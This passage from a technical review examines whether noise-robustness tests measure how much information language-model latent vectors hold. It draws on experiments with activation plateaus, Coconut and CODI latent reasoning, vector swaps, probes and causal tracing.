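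The most detailed follow-up is Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). In Gemma-2-9B, they rotated early latent vectors towards directions that represent concepts such as gender or wealth. They obtained each direction by averaging the differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They measured how far they had to rotate the vector before the output left its plateau. When they measured the effect by KL divergence, directions differed in sensitivity by a factor of up to about 70.

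They also tested mixtures of two directions. If a model responds equally to two directions, and only the overall size of the disturbance matters, an equal mixture leaves the plateau at the same size as either direction alone. Their formula has an exponent p, and the mixture has to be larger by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p).

This factor is 1 when p = 2. For concept directions, the median p was 2.30, which gives a factor of about 1.05. For random directions, p was about 2. The result held in five other models. A 5% difference is small, but the concept directions are probably imperfect. In a toy network whose true features were known, p was 3 to 3.4 for those features and fell towards 2 as the tested directions moved away from them.

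Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may reflect a general learned robustness instead of error correction. Either way, a single noise tolerance averages over directions that affect the model very differently. For example, Finlayson and colleagues made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse a harmless request with a targeted shift that moved a single token's vector into the basin associated with refusals.

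### Noise stability in the theory of generalisation

Researchers had measured how networks react to noise for other purposes before anyone studied plateaus in language models. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018), Arora, Ge and colleagues wanted to explain why networks with more parameters than training examples still do well on new data. They added Gaussian noise, 10% as long as the original input, to the inputs of layers in VGG-19, an image classifier. The relative error shrank rapidly as the noise passed through the higher layers.

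They define noise sensitivity as the average squared change in the output divided by the squared length of the undisturbed output, with noise scaled to the length of the input. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix M, this equals

‖M‖²‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Averaging the coordinates of vector A gives a sensitivity of 1, and copying every coordinate of vector B gives 100. These numbers happen to match the number of bits in each vector, but a layer that copies only the first coordinate of B also has a sensitivity of 100, and its output conveys 1 bit.

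Arora and colleagues used low sensitivity to show that they could replace the layers with ones that have fewer effective parameters, which limits the expected error on new data. The compression in their title refers to the network's weights, and they make no claim about how much information its latent vectors hold.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) uses noise stability to measure how simple a function is. It compares the function's output for an input X with its output for Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z, where Z is independent noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. The stability is the average product of the two outputs. If the function multiplies k independent inputs of variance 1, its stability is ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.9, that is 0.9 for a single input but only 0.35 for a product of ten. The same latent vector can therefore look robust or fragile depending on which function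 the later layers compute from it. The paper also found that rewarding stability during training sped up learning by about 35% on algorithmic tasks and 75% on next-token prediction.

### Bits needed to change the model

One commenter on an online forum argues that adding Gaussian noise to a model's weights does give an unbiased estimate of how many bits it would take to update the model to respond more strongly in a chosen direction. The commenter also says that noise on latent vectors gives nearly the same result because networks are almost linear.

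This is based on a sound idea, which is that a weight needs fewer bits when the model tolerates more error in it. Suppose a weight can lie anywhere in a range of length 1. If the model works as long as the weight is correct to within a cell of width 1/8, three bits are enough to specify it. If cells of width 1/4 are good enough, two bits are enough.

But these bits measure how much information is needed to specify or change the model, not how much information a latent vector contains about the input. The step from weights to latent vectors is also doubtful, because an almost linear network would not have flat plateaus separated by sharp jumps. The commenter concedes that the estimate is exact only for nonsingular models, roughly those in which every small change to the weights changes the function. Neural networks are far from nonsingular, and correcting the estimate would require many expensive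 training runs with noise.

### Controls that answer part of the objection

Defenders of noise tests can reply that the objection applies to a poorly controlled test, and that suitable controls would separate the effect of content from the other influences. The table shows how five such controls would work for the three example vectors.

| Control | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep independent noise: σ at which noise makes 10% of output bits wrong | 7.8 | 0.78 | Never |
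| Match the noise to the vectors' covariance: σ at which noise makes 10% of output bits wrong | 0.78 | 0.78 | Never |
| Train a new decoder on vectors with independent noise of σ = 1: bits recovered | 1 | At least 37 | At least 37 |
| Swap in the vector from another random input: share of output bits that change | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Plant a random 100-bit message in the input: bits recovered without noise | 1 | 100 | 100 |

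Testing at a range of noise levels keeps an experimenter from drawing conclusions from one convenient level, such as one where every vector is still on its plateau. But it doesn't correct for redundancy. Vector A's 100 copies still give it ten times vector B's noise tolerance.

Matching the covariance removes this advantage. The experimenter draws the noise from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix as the vectors, multiplied by σ². Coordinates that are copies of one another then receive the same noise, so averaging them no longer helps. If the vectors become ten times as large, so does the noise, and a coordinate that never varies receives none. Vectors A and B now have the same noise tolerance, even though B holds 100 times as much information. Matching the covariance also doesn't make the disturbance fully natural. Finlayson and colleagues could distinguish real vectors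 from synthetic ones with matching covariance by how much the layers changed the vectors' length, with maximum AUCs of 0.965 to 0.997.

Training a new decoder on noised vectors separates information that the noise erased from information that the original layers fail to read. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity for noisy prompts. A model that fails on such a prompt may have represented the corrupted words badly, or it may have recognised the corruption but failed to suppress its effects. The researchers therefore trained linear probes to detect corrupted tokens from the latent vectors. The same approach works when the noise is in the vectors instead of the text. A new decoder can also find the information in vector C that the network ignores. By training decoders to minimise squared error at many noise levels, researchers can approximate the curve that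 the I-MMSE relation requires.

Swapping vectors tests whether the network uses the information a vector holds. The replacement comes from a real input, so it is less likely than noise to disrupt the network merely by being unusual. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) combines the two approaches in a small language model. It replaces the latent vector at the second mention of a name with either a vector from a prompt containing a different name or a random vector of the same length. Both replacements disrupt the original vector, but only the first introduces another name, so comparing them separates the effect of content from that of disruption. Researchers have also swapped vectors in latent-reasoning models.

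If a swap changes nothing, the network may not have used the vector, or it may have got the same information by another path. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by blocking the other path and repeating the swap. Removing the context, as Finlayson and colleagues did for a different purpose, would stop attention from supplying the answer from earlier tokens, but it could also make the task impossible.

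Planting a random message in a latent vector gives the clearest absolute number of bits, because the experimenter knows the message's entropy exactly. The experimenter can then add noise and measure how many of those bits a decoder still recovers at a given precision. But the number of bits comes from the decoder, and the noise only sets the precision.

This result also applies only to messages the experimenter planted. A network may preserve a random string when the task requires it but discard most of an ordinary question. Vector C would pass the test with all 100 bits, so to find out whether the network uses the message, an experimenter would still have to swap it for another and see whether the output changes.

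## Tests on latent reasoning vectors

Controls for noise tests are especially useful for models that reason in latent vectors, because these models leave no written steps to check. Researchers have swapped, removed, disturbed and decoded these vectors. When disturbing the vectors doesn't change a model's answers, the vectors may hold little information, the model may not use the information they hold, or its later steps may correct small errors.

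### How Coconut and CODI work

A model that reasons in text picks a token at each position, and that token becomes the next input. Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought) reasons without picking tokens.

1. A special marker after the question starts the latent phase.
2. The model computes its final-layer latent vector at the current position and uses this vector as the input at the next position.
3. It repeats this a fixed number of times, usually five or six in the studies below.
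4. A second marker ends the latent phase, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

Training begins with a model that writes out every step. In each stage, latent vectors replace one more written step, until no written steps remain. CODI, a related method, trains a model that reasons in writing alongside one that reasons in latent vectors, and makes their latent vectors similar at one key token. It also passes each latent vector through a small two-layer network before using it as the next input.

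Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, compared the two methods with written reasoning and with immediate answers, using two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. GSM8k-Aug is a version of GSM8k with additional training problems.

| Reasoning | GSM8k-Aug, GPT-2 (%) | GSM8k-Aug, Llama (%) | ProsQA, GPT-2 (%) | ProsQA, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
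| None | 16.8 | 30.1 | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| Written | 41.6 | 59.4 | 74.2 | 95.2 |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 35.7 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 99.0 |

In both methods, the model can still read the question through attention while it writes the answer.

### What the vectors could carry

The main theoretical attraction of latent reasoning is bandwidth. Chen and colleagues compare upper limits for the two kinds of reasoning. Written reasoning of N tokens from a vocabulary of size |V| can convey at most N log₂|V| bits. Latent reasoning can convey at most

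T · g · d · B_eff bits,

where T is the number of reasoning steps, g the number of vectors per step, d the number of coordinates per vector, and B_eff the number of reliable bits per coordinate.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each token conveys at most 15.6 bits. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's written-reasoning model produced an average of 31 tokens per GSM8k-Aug problem, including the answer, which gives a limit of about 484 bits. Six latent vectors of 768 coordinates each have 4,608 coordinates in total, so they would match this limit with about 0.1 reliable bits per coordinate. By the capacity formula, they could reach that rate even if the noise's standard deviation were 2.5 times the signal's. If it were only 0.2 times the signal's, the limit for the six vectors together would be about 10,800 bits.

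But the vectors can't hold that much information about an ordinary question. The model computes them from the question alone, and a question of 60 GPT-2 tokens contains at most 937 bits. The model makes no random choices during the latent phase, so anyone who knows the question and the model's weights can predict every vector exactly. Chen and colleagues' limit applies to the information that the vectors add once the question is known, which is zero for a deterministic model such as Coconut.

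Latent vectors can still help by holding the results of a computation. The question "What is 17 × 24?" determines the answer, 408, but a simple decoder can't extract it from the question. A latent vector that represents 408 directly increases the usable information about the product without increasing the mutual information. The advantage of latent reasoning must therefore come from making information easier for later steps to use, which the storage limit does not measure.

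### Whether tokens correct errors

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* argues that written reasoning has an advantage in precise calculation because choosing a token removes small errors. Suppose a model is about to write "70" and slight noise shifts the scores of all tokens. If "70" still has the highest score, the model writes the same token and the noise doesn't reach the next step. Latent reasoning skips this choice, so noise in the vector carries into the next step.

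For example, suppose a calculation has six steps, each of which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to a whole number. If the model rounds after every step, the chance of a mistake is 1.2% per step and about 7% over all six. If it rounds only at the end, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.49, and the result is wrong 31% of the time.

The paper gives a formula for the growth of the error in latent reasoning. Let each step add independent noise of variance σ² to each of d coordinates, and let L be the factor by which a step stretches the differences between vectors. After M steps, the average squared error is

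dσ² · (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²).

| Stretching factor L | Error after 1 step (in units of dσ²) | Error after 6 steps | With more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | Levels off |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | Grows steadily |
| 1.5 | 1 | 103 | Grows exponentially |

The formula is exact only if every step stretches all differences equally. The paper defines L as the largest possible stretch, so the formula gives an upper limit for a real network. The first row shows that errors in continuous vectors don't have to accumulate indefinitely. If the layers shrink small differences, they correct errors without choosing a token. The activation plateaus in GPT-2 suggest that language models do this to some extent.

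Tokens also give only limited protection against noise. The paper proves that written reasoning is immune to noise that doesn't change the choice of token, which is true almost by definition. When noise does change the choice, all later steps build on a wrong token.

How much noise it takes to change a token depends on the model's certainty. If the most likely token has probability p, its score exceeds every other token's by at least ln(p/(1 − p)). This minimum gap is about 4.6 for p = 0.99 and zero for p = 0.5. A token with a probability of 0.99 is therefore hard to change, but it also conveys little that the preceding text didn't already imply, at most about 0.24 bits in GPT-2's vocabulary.

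The paper cites Coconut's weak results on GSM8k as evidence that errors accumulate. But CODI, which also reasons without choosing tokens, did about as well as written reasoning with GPT-2 and only slightly worse with Llama, so the lack of token choices can't fully explain Coconut's lower score.

### Swapping one question's reasoning for another's

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether latent vectors affect a model's answers. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, to reason either with Coconut or in writing. They then gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and swapped the reasoning between randomly chosen questions. In the Coconut version, they swapped five latent vectors per question.

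| Reasoning | Accuracy before swap (%) | Accuracy after swap (%) | Answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 62.8 | 43.4 | 52.8 |
| Latent | 60.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |

The swap changed more than a sixth of the answers, so the latent vectors had some influence. But it corrected about as many answers as it spoiled, so the vectors' specific content apparently did not help the model answer correctly. Swapping written reasoning was much more harmful, partly because the swapped text, besides lacking useful information, may explicitly support an answer to a different question.

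In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to change the persona in a model's answers. They trained linear probes to recognise the persona from latent vectors, then shifted the vectors in directions that changed the probes' predictions. GPT-4o, another language model, judged whether the answers showed the intended persona.

| Model | Written reasoning, before → after (%) | Latent reasoning, before → after (%) |
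|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26 → 100 | 3 → 3.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | 31.25 → 46.75 | 22 → 17.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 → 93.75 | 7.5 → 9.5 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 22 → 75.25 | 7.5 → 6.25 |

The swap replaced each vector with a real one, and the persona experiment shifted vectors in chosen directions, so neither used random noise. Such changes are better than random noise for testing whether a model uses particular content. However, the persona experiment tested only one property, and a vector that stores an intermediate result doesn't need to represent it. The researchers also shifted only five positions in the latent version, while written reasoning with a similar number of steps would normally have many more tokens to shift.

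Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent vectors are placeholders that lack the information needed for reasoning. They thus treat robustness as a sign that information is absent, the opposite of the view that robust vectors must be rich in information. Their results better support the narrower conclusion that these models hardly used the vectors' content to answer these questions. The vectors might hold information that the later layers don't use, or that the model can also get from the question. Training may also have contributed, because ProntoQA does little to make a model rely on latent vectors.

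### When the model doesn't need the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested how many latent vectors a model needs by ending the latent phase early. They inserted the end marker after zero to five vectors instead of the usual six, and recorded the number of vectors after which the answer stayed the same as with all six.

On the logic puzzles in ProntoQA and ProsQA, Coconut and CODI rarely needed any latent vectors to reach their usual answers, while the corresponding models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. On GSM8k-Aug, the latent models did need their vectors. The GPT-2 versions generally settled on an answer after half to two-thirds of the latent phase, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's workshop version of the study.

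Coconut scored 98.0% on ProsQA with GPT-2, while a model without reasoning scored 76.0%. The comparison was unequal, because Coconut had also trained on written reasoning steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could each answer immediately, reason in writing or reason with latent vectors, so that all three modes had the same training. On both sets of logic puzzles, Coconut's latent mode did no better than immediate answers, and CODI's was within 0.4 percentage points of them. Coconut's earlier advantage apparently came from its training rather than its latent vectors.

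These results suggest a simple explanation for the noise test in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, in which accuracy on ProsQA remained relatively stable while accuracy on GSM8k fell quickly. If a model can solve ProsQA without latent vectors, it should also tolerate noise in them, whatever they represent. The paper instead attributes the difference to the kind of reasoning involved, arguing that latent vectors can represent several possible paths at once, which suits exploration but makes exact calculation fragile. If the model doesn't need the vectors to solve ProsQA, the noise result is not evidence that they hold several paths.

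Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping experiment shows that the vectors are unnecessary, but the vectors could still contain information that the model uses when they are present. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that a model might perform a search during the latent phase and also have another way to reach the same answer without it.

Models can tolerate much more noise when they keep access to the question. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined models that run the same block of layers several times. When the model re-read the input on every pass, its answers stayed fairly similar to the noiseless ones under noise fifty times as large as the latent state, but when it only carried its state forward, similarity collapsed at four times.

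### Noise as a measure of confidence

Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, used noise to find out when a model's answer is reliable. They tested five language models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters on GSM8k, its variant GSM-Symbolic, and MMLU. None of the models had been trained for latent reasoning, but Jerge and Evans fed each model's latent vectors back to it as input for up to eight steps.

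They first measured accuracy at noise levels from zero to fifty times the length of the latent vector. In every model, accuracy stayed fairly stable under weak noise, then fell steeply as the noise grew, and levelled off near the score for random answers. An S-shaped (sigmoid) curve fitted the results with an R² of at least 0.94. When the noise was 0.2 times as long as the vector, accuracy was within 2% to 5% of its original value.

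If the vector's length is a fair guide to its variance, applying the capacity formula to this result gives the familiar figure of about 8,400 bits for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, whose latent vectors have 3,584 coordinates. This is only an upper limit, and the task might not require any information from the vector. The models had not learned to store reasoning in these vectors, and they still had access to the question. They also wrote out reasoning after the latent phase, so they could work out the answer then.

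The S-shape of the accuracy curve doesn't show how much information the vector holds either. Suppose each question has its own threshold, the noise level at which the model stops answering it correctly. The accuracy at any noise level is the share of questions with higher thresholds. If most thresholds lie in the same range, accuracy stays high below that range, falls within it and stays low above it. The curve describes how the thresholds vary between questions. It would have the same shape if strong noise merely disrupted the later layers and the original vector held nothing useful.

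Jerge and Evans use the curve to choose a noise level that varies the model's reasoning without ruining its accuracy. They don't interpret the curve as a measure of content. For each question, they run the model five times, each time with different random noise of 0.2 times the vector's length. If enough of the answers agree, the system gives that answer; otherwise it gives none.

Agreement among the five answers worked well as a measure of confidence. On GSM8k, every model was right more than 90% of the time when all five answers agreed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B normally answered 62.0% of the questions correctly. Its five answers agreed on 31.4% of the questions, and 95.2% of those answers were correct. Across models and datasets, error rates were typically 40% to 70% when few answers agreed and below 15% when all five did.

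The same figures show why sensitivity to noise is weak evidence of missing information. Without noise, the DeepSeek model answered 62.0% of the questions correctly, but all five noisy runs agreed on only 31.4%. The model therefore answered at least 30.6% of the questions correctly without noise but inconsistently with it. The undisturbed model had enough information to answer these questions, even though noise could change its answers.

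### Reading the steps from the vectors

Decoding can show that latent vectors hold content, even if the model is robust to disturbances in them. For GSM8k-Aug, where the vectors matter, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked in them for the intermediate results of known solutions. In one problem, the task is to find how long Carmen spent on three crossword puzzles at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. A correct solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

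1. They applied the model's own output layer to each latent vector and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens.
2. They started from the final answer, 70, and searched the lists at earlier positions for the numbers that produce it, 30 and 40.
3. They then looked for the numbers behind each of these, again at earlier positions or in the question.
4. They counted the solution as found if they could locate every step. They ignored operators such as + and ×, which the vectors rarely revealed.

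In the Carmen problem, 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order as Coconut's top tokens, with other tokens at the positions between them. The workshop version covers only GPT-2 and reports a recoverable solution for 71% (CODI) to 93% (Coconut) of correctly answered problems. The fuller version adds Llama, which widens the range to 65–93%. Both versions report 24–36% for incorrectly answered problems.

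These figures depend on letting the search take numbers from the question. When it could not, it still succeeded for 65% of Coconut's correct answers with GPT-2, but for only 8% to 17% in the other three models, whose latent vectors mainly represented intermediate results rather than the original numbers.

The search could also succeed by chance, since each list contains ten tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked this by looking for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases. This is strong evidence that the vectors contain information about the specific problem.

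In a further experiment, which did not require a known solution, Dilgren and Wiegreffe proposed a calculation that could have produced the number in a latent vector. They then changed one number in the question and checked whether the number in the vector changed accordingly. They ran this check with three altered questions for each step. For Coconut with GPT-2, 93% of correct answers had a full chain of steps that each passed at least one check, and 67% had a full chain in which every step passed all three. With Llama, Coconut's rates were up to 49 percentage points lower.

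Even successful decoding demonstrates far less information than the storage limit allows. If a problem has three results, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, recovering all three demonstrates about 30 bits. Real results are more predictable, so recovering them would usually demonstrate less. The vectors may hold more information than these experiments show.

Decoding also succeeded less often on longer solutions. For Coconut with GPT-2, the search succeeded on 99% of correctly answered two-step problems but only 38% of five-step ones. Some decline is inevitable because the search must find every step, but if it found each step as reliably as in the two-step problems, it would still succeed on about 97% of the five-step problems. The larger drop fits the theory that errors accumulate, but the five-step figure comes from only 13 problems, and six latent vectors leave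 little room for a long solution.

### Training methods and the Unified Latent Probe

A model's training also affects whether its latent vectors hold reasoning steps. Chen and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on GSM8k-Aug with different kinds of supervision.

| Training method | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only, no reasoning | 18.7 |
| Latent reasoning, supervised only by the final answer | 18.7 |
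| Latent reasoning, replacing written steps in stages | 31.2 |
| The same, with a decoder that must reconstruct each step (two vectors per step) | 39.1 |
| Written reasoning | 43.1 |

Latent vectors did not help when the model learned only from final answers. The training signal was concentrated on the first vector and much weaker for later ones. Latent reasoning helped considerably when the model learned from written steps. With one vector per step, adding the decoder raised accuracy from 31.2% to 34.9%, and a second vector added another 4.2 points.

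Chen and colleagues used their Unified Latent Probe, which reconstructs written steps, to test whether such vectors are mere placeholders. The probe has the same design for every trained model, so they could compare its losses across models. As with other probes, the lower the loss, the higher the proven minimum of mutual information between the vectors and the steps.

The loss was high for the models that learned only from final answers, lower for the model that replaced written steps in stages, and lowest for the one that also learned to make its steps reconstructible. Accuracy rose as the loss fell. Zhang and colleagues' description of latent vectors as placeholders therefore seems plausible for models trained only on final answers, but it doesn't fit the models that learned from written steps.

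The best model has an advantage on this probe because the probe closely resembles its reconstruction training. But learning to reconstruct steps was not enough, since a model that combined reconstruction with final-answer supervision still had a high probe loss and reached only 18.2% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the information in the vectors strictly limits accuracy. A probe can show that the vectors contain at least a certain amount of information, but not that they contain no more, as they partly acknowledge when they call their estimate conservative. The link between loss and accuracy is also only a correlation across a few training methods. Supervision on written steps could improve both the model's ability to solve problems and the readability of its vectors, without one causing the other.

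They also found that the probe's loss rose from the first latent vector to the sixth, which they interpret as information decaying along the chain. This fits the argument that latent reasoning accumulates errors. However, the loss could also rise because later steps are harder to predict in general. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to subtract each loss from the entropy of the step the probe is predicting.

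### Readable content with little influence

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* tested what latent vectors contain and how much they affect the model's answers. A linear map could turn them into good approximations of the latent vectors from written reasoning. When the researchers applied the model's output layer directly to the latent vectors, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time. They also changed the vectors and counted how many final answers changed.

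| Change | Answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7 |
| Replace them with those from another problem | 2.5 |
| Turn an early vector towards the answer | 21.5 |
| Adjust an early vector to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1 |
| Replace written reasoning with that from another problem | 95.0 |

Removing all of the early latent vectors left almost nine in ten answers unchanged, although the paper calls these vectors critical to the outcome. Replacing them with vectors from another problem had even less effect. The presence of vectors in those positions therefore seems to have mattered more than their content. This fits the result of Zhang and colleagues' swap experiment and suggests that the model derived most answers from the question itself.

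The small adjustments to an early vector changed more answers than removing every vector did, which shows that the later layers respond strongly to certain changes. It doesn't show that the vector originally held the answer, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction of the adjustment and so supplied information that the model might not have had. Random noise would rarely point in such a direction, so a noise-robustness test could make the same vectors appear much less influential.

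The paper also interprets the replacement experiment as evidence that latent vectors transfer a reasoning plan, because 48.3% of replacements moved the model towards the other problem's answer. But if replacements with no useful content were equally likely to move the model towards or away from that answer, about 50% would move it towards the answer. Because the replacements also changed only 2.5% of answers, the evidence for a transferable plan is weak.

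The evidence that the vectors hold reasoning steps is also weaker than in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study. The paper compares its linear map with the unchanged latent vectors. A map that produced the same average vector for every problem might also beat that baseline without recovering anything specific to each problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe rule out this explanation for their results by comparing with solutions to other problems.

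## What researchers use in practice

The noise-robustness test could be a standard way to measure information without being sound. Four signs would show that it is standard.

1. Reviews of the field list it as a way to measure information.
2. Shared software implements it.
3. Papers use it without having to defend it.
4. Researchers agree on the type of noise, how to set its size and what to report.

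A handful of reviews and papers show which methods specialists treat as normal, but they can't establish what researchers use in every branch of machine learning.

### What reviews list

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes training a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between latent vectors and a chosen property. It then reviews the refinements proposed by 2021, including control tasks, control functions, description length, baseline probes trained on networks with random weights, and interventions that remove a property from the vectors. It does not list adding noise to the vectors as a refinement.

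The review describes one refinement, the control dataset, which tests whether a network can encode information it doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' vectors. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of latent vectors are hard to make, but that good controls allow relative claims about how easily a decoder can extract a property.

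The methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published five years later, are similar. The survey counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing latent vectors and says that researchers often use mutual information to estimate how strongly a vector encodes a property. It recommends control tasks, simple probes, comparisons across layers, and repeated runs with different random seeds and data. To find out whether a model uses the property, it recommends activation patching, which swaps in vectors from another run, or amnesic probing, which erases the direction w that a linear probe has found in a vector h:

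h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²)·w.

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along w = (1, 0) gives (0, 4). This leaves the other directions intact, unlike adding noise to every coordinate.

Gaussian noise does appear in the survey, as a baseline for judging reconstructions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rebuilds a latent vector from a small number of features. To test the rebuilt vector, researchers compare the model's loss with the original vector, with the reconstruction, and with a replacement that contains nothing specific to the input. The replacement can be zeros, the average vector or noise with the layer's usual statistics. The share of the loss recovered is

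(L_replacement − L_reconstruction) / (L_replacement − L_original).

Suppose the loss is 3 with the original vector, 3.5 with the reconstruction and 8 with noise. The reconstruction recovers 90% of the loss. If the average vector replaces the noise as the baseline and gives a loss of 5, the same reconstruction recovers 75%. According to the survey, a value near 100% indicates that the reconstruction preserves most of the information, or more exactly, that the later layers can predict almost as well with it as with the original. The noise only sets the zero point of the scale, and nobody records how much of it the model can withstand.

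Two other reviews of language-model research describe the same methods. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists probing and causal interventions, such as activation patching, as common ways to find out what a model computes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) labels papers by how they locate the relevant part of a model, with categories such as causal attribution and circuit discovery. In research on latent reasoning, Zhu and colleagues compare bandwidth using storage sizes, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* uses three kinds of probe to examine the vectors' structure, content and causal role.

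Adding noise to measure information is most established in research on information planes. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review, cites the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues alongside estimators based on nearest neighbours, trained networks and other measures of entropy. In Goldfeld's approach, the noise is part of the network, and the estimator computes mutual information directly rather than inferring the number of bits from a fall in accuracy.

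Some of this research needs no noise. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), every neuron outputs 0 or 1, so a layer of d neurons has at most 2ᵈ states and its vectors hold at most d bits about the input. The researchers estimate the information by counting how often each state occurs. Binary outputs avoid the problem of unlimited precision, but the estimate still requires large samples. In a test with 1,000 random binary vectors, it became inaccurate at about eight coordinates and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while the true entropy kept rising.

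### Software, habits and protocols

The evidence on shared software is indirect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* names several public benchmarks: MIB tests methods for finding circuits and causal variables, AxBench tests steering, RAVEL tests whether methods can locate features, and SAEBench tests sparse autoencoders. As the survey describes them, none uses noise tolerance to score information content. A library could still offer such a score, so it remains unclear whether researchers have shared software for these tests.

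Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, add noise through forward hooks, pieces of code that change a layer's output while the model runs. The same hooks can swap vectors or erase directions. Software for measuring information would have to add noise, convert the results into bits, and state the assumptions behind the conversion.

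Noise-robustness tests don't meet the third mark either. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy object to measuring information in deterministic networks by adding noise, and studies of latent reasoning draw opposite conclusions from robustness. Anyone who reported noise tolerance as a number of bits would have to address both problems. Probes have critics too, but researchers have responded with controls that others can adopt.

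There is also no common protocol. Even a few studies that disturb latent vectors differ in almost every choice.

| Study | How it sets the size of the disturbance | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* | Share of noise in a blend | Problems solved in at least one of five attempts |
| Jerge and Evans | Relative to the vector's length | Accuracy |
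| Morris and colleagues | Fixed standard deviation | Search quality and overlap with the original text |
| Heimersheim and Mendel | Angle of rotation | Change in the model's predictions |
| Bell | Change in the model's predictions | Prompts identified |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | Fixed standard deviation, with a separate range for each model | Multiple-choice accuracy |

This is weaker evidence against noise tests than it may seem, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a lack of standardised evaluation across interpretability. But the choice of scale matters a great deal for noise. Fornasiere and colleagues had to find a suitable range of noise strengths for each of their eight models. The lower limit was the strongest noise at which a model still could not tell which of two sentences they had disturbed. The upper limit was the strongest noise at which it still answered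 at least 95% of simple questions about the sentences. They set limits in the same way for dropout, which zeroes a share p of the coordinates and enlarges the others to compensate.

| Model | Lower limit for noise (σ) | Upper limit for noise (σ) | Upper limit for dropout (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.52 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.46 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.68 |
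| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

Noise with σ = 0.05 is more than ten times what the Mistral model tolerates, but it has no noticeable effect on Qwen3-32B. Judging by its upper limit, Seed-OSS-36B tolerates almost 70 times as much noise as the Mistral model.

The dropout results suggest that most of this difference comes from the scale of the vectors. Dropout disturbs each coordinate with a standard deviation of √(p/(1 − p)) times the coordinate's value. In these relative terms, the upper limits are about 1.0 for the Mistral model and 2.5 for Seed-OSS-36B, so the gap shrinks from almost 70-fold to about 2.4-fold. The comparison is rough because dropout and Gaussian noise disturb the vectors differently, but ranking these models by σ alone would be a poor measure of the information in their vectors.

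### Noise for other purposes

Machine learning researchers routinely add noise, but mostly for reasons other than measuring how much information a latent vector holds. Some learn noise levels to rank words or pixels by importance, and Jerge and Evans use noise to judge how far to trust an answer. Neither these methods nor the following examples produce a measurement in bits.

**Locating facts.** Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses noise to find where a language model retrieves a fact. The procedure for a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" has four steps.

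1. Run the model and save its latent vectors.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" and run the model again, so that "Paris" becomes unlikely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the saved vectors at its original layer and position.
4. Record how much of the probability of "Paris" returns, then repeat the test for other layers and positions.

Suppose a model assigns "Paris" a probability of 80% without noise, 10% with noise, and 45% with noise after the experimenter restores one vector. Restoring the vector recovers half of the lost probability, which is evidence that the vector carries something the model uses to retrieve the fact. The experimenter adds noise only to disrupt the answer. The amount recovered doesn't show how much information the vector holds, because a vector that encoded only "Paris" could restore the answer as well as one that encoded the tower's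 whole history.

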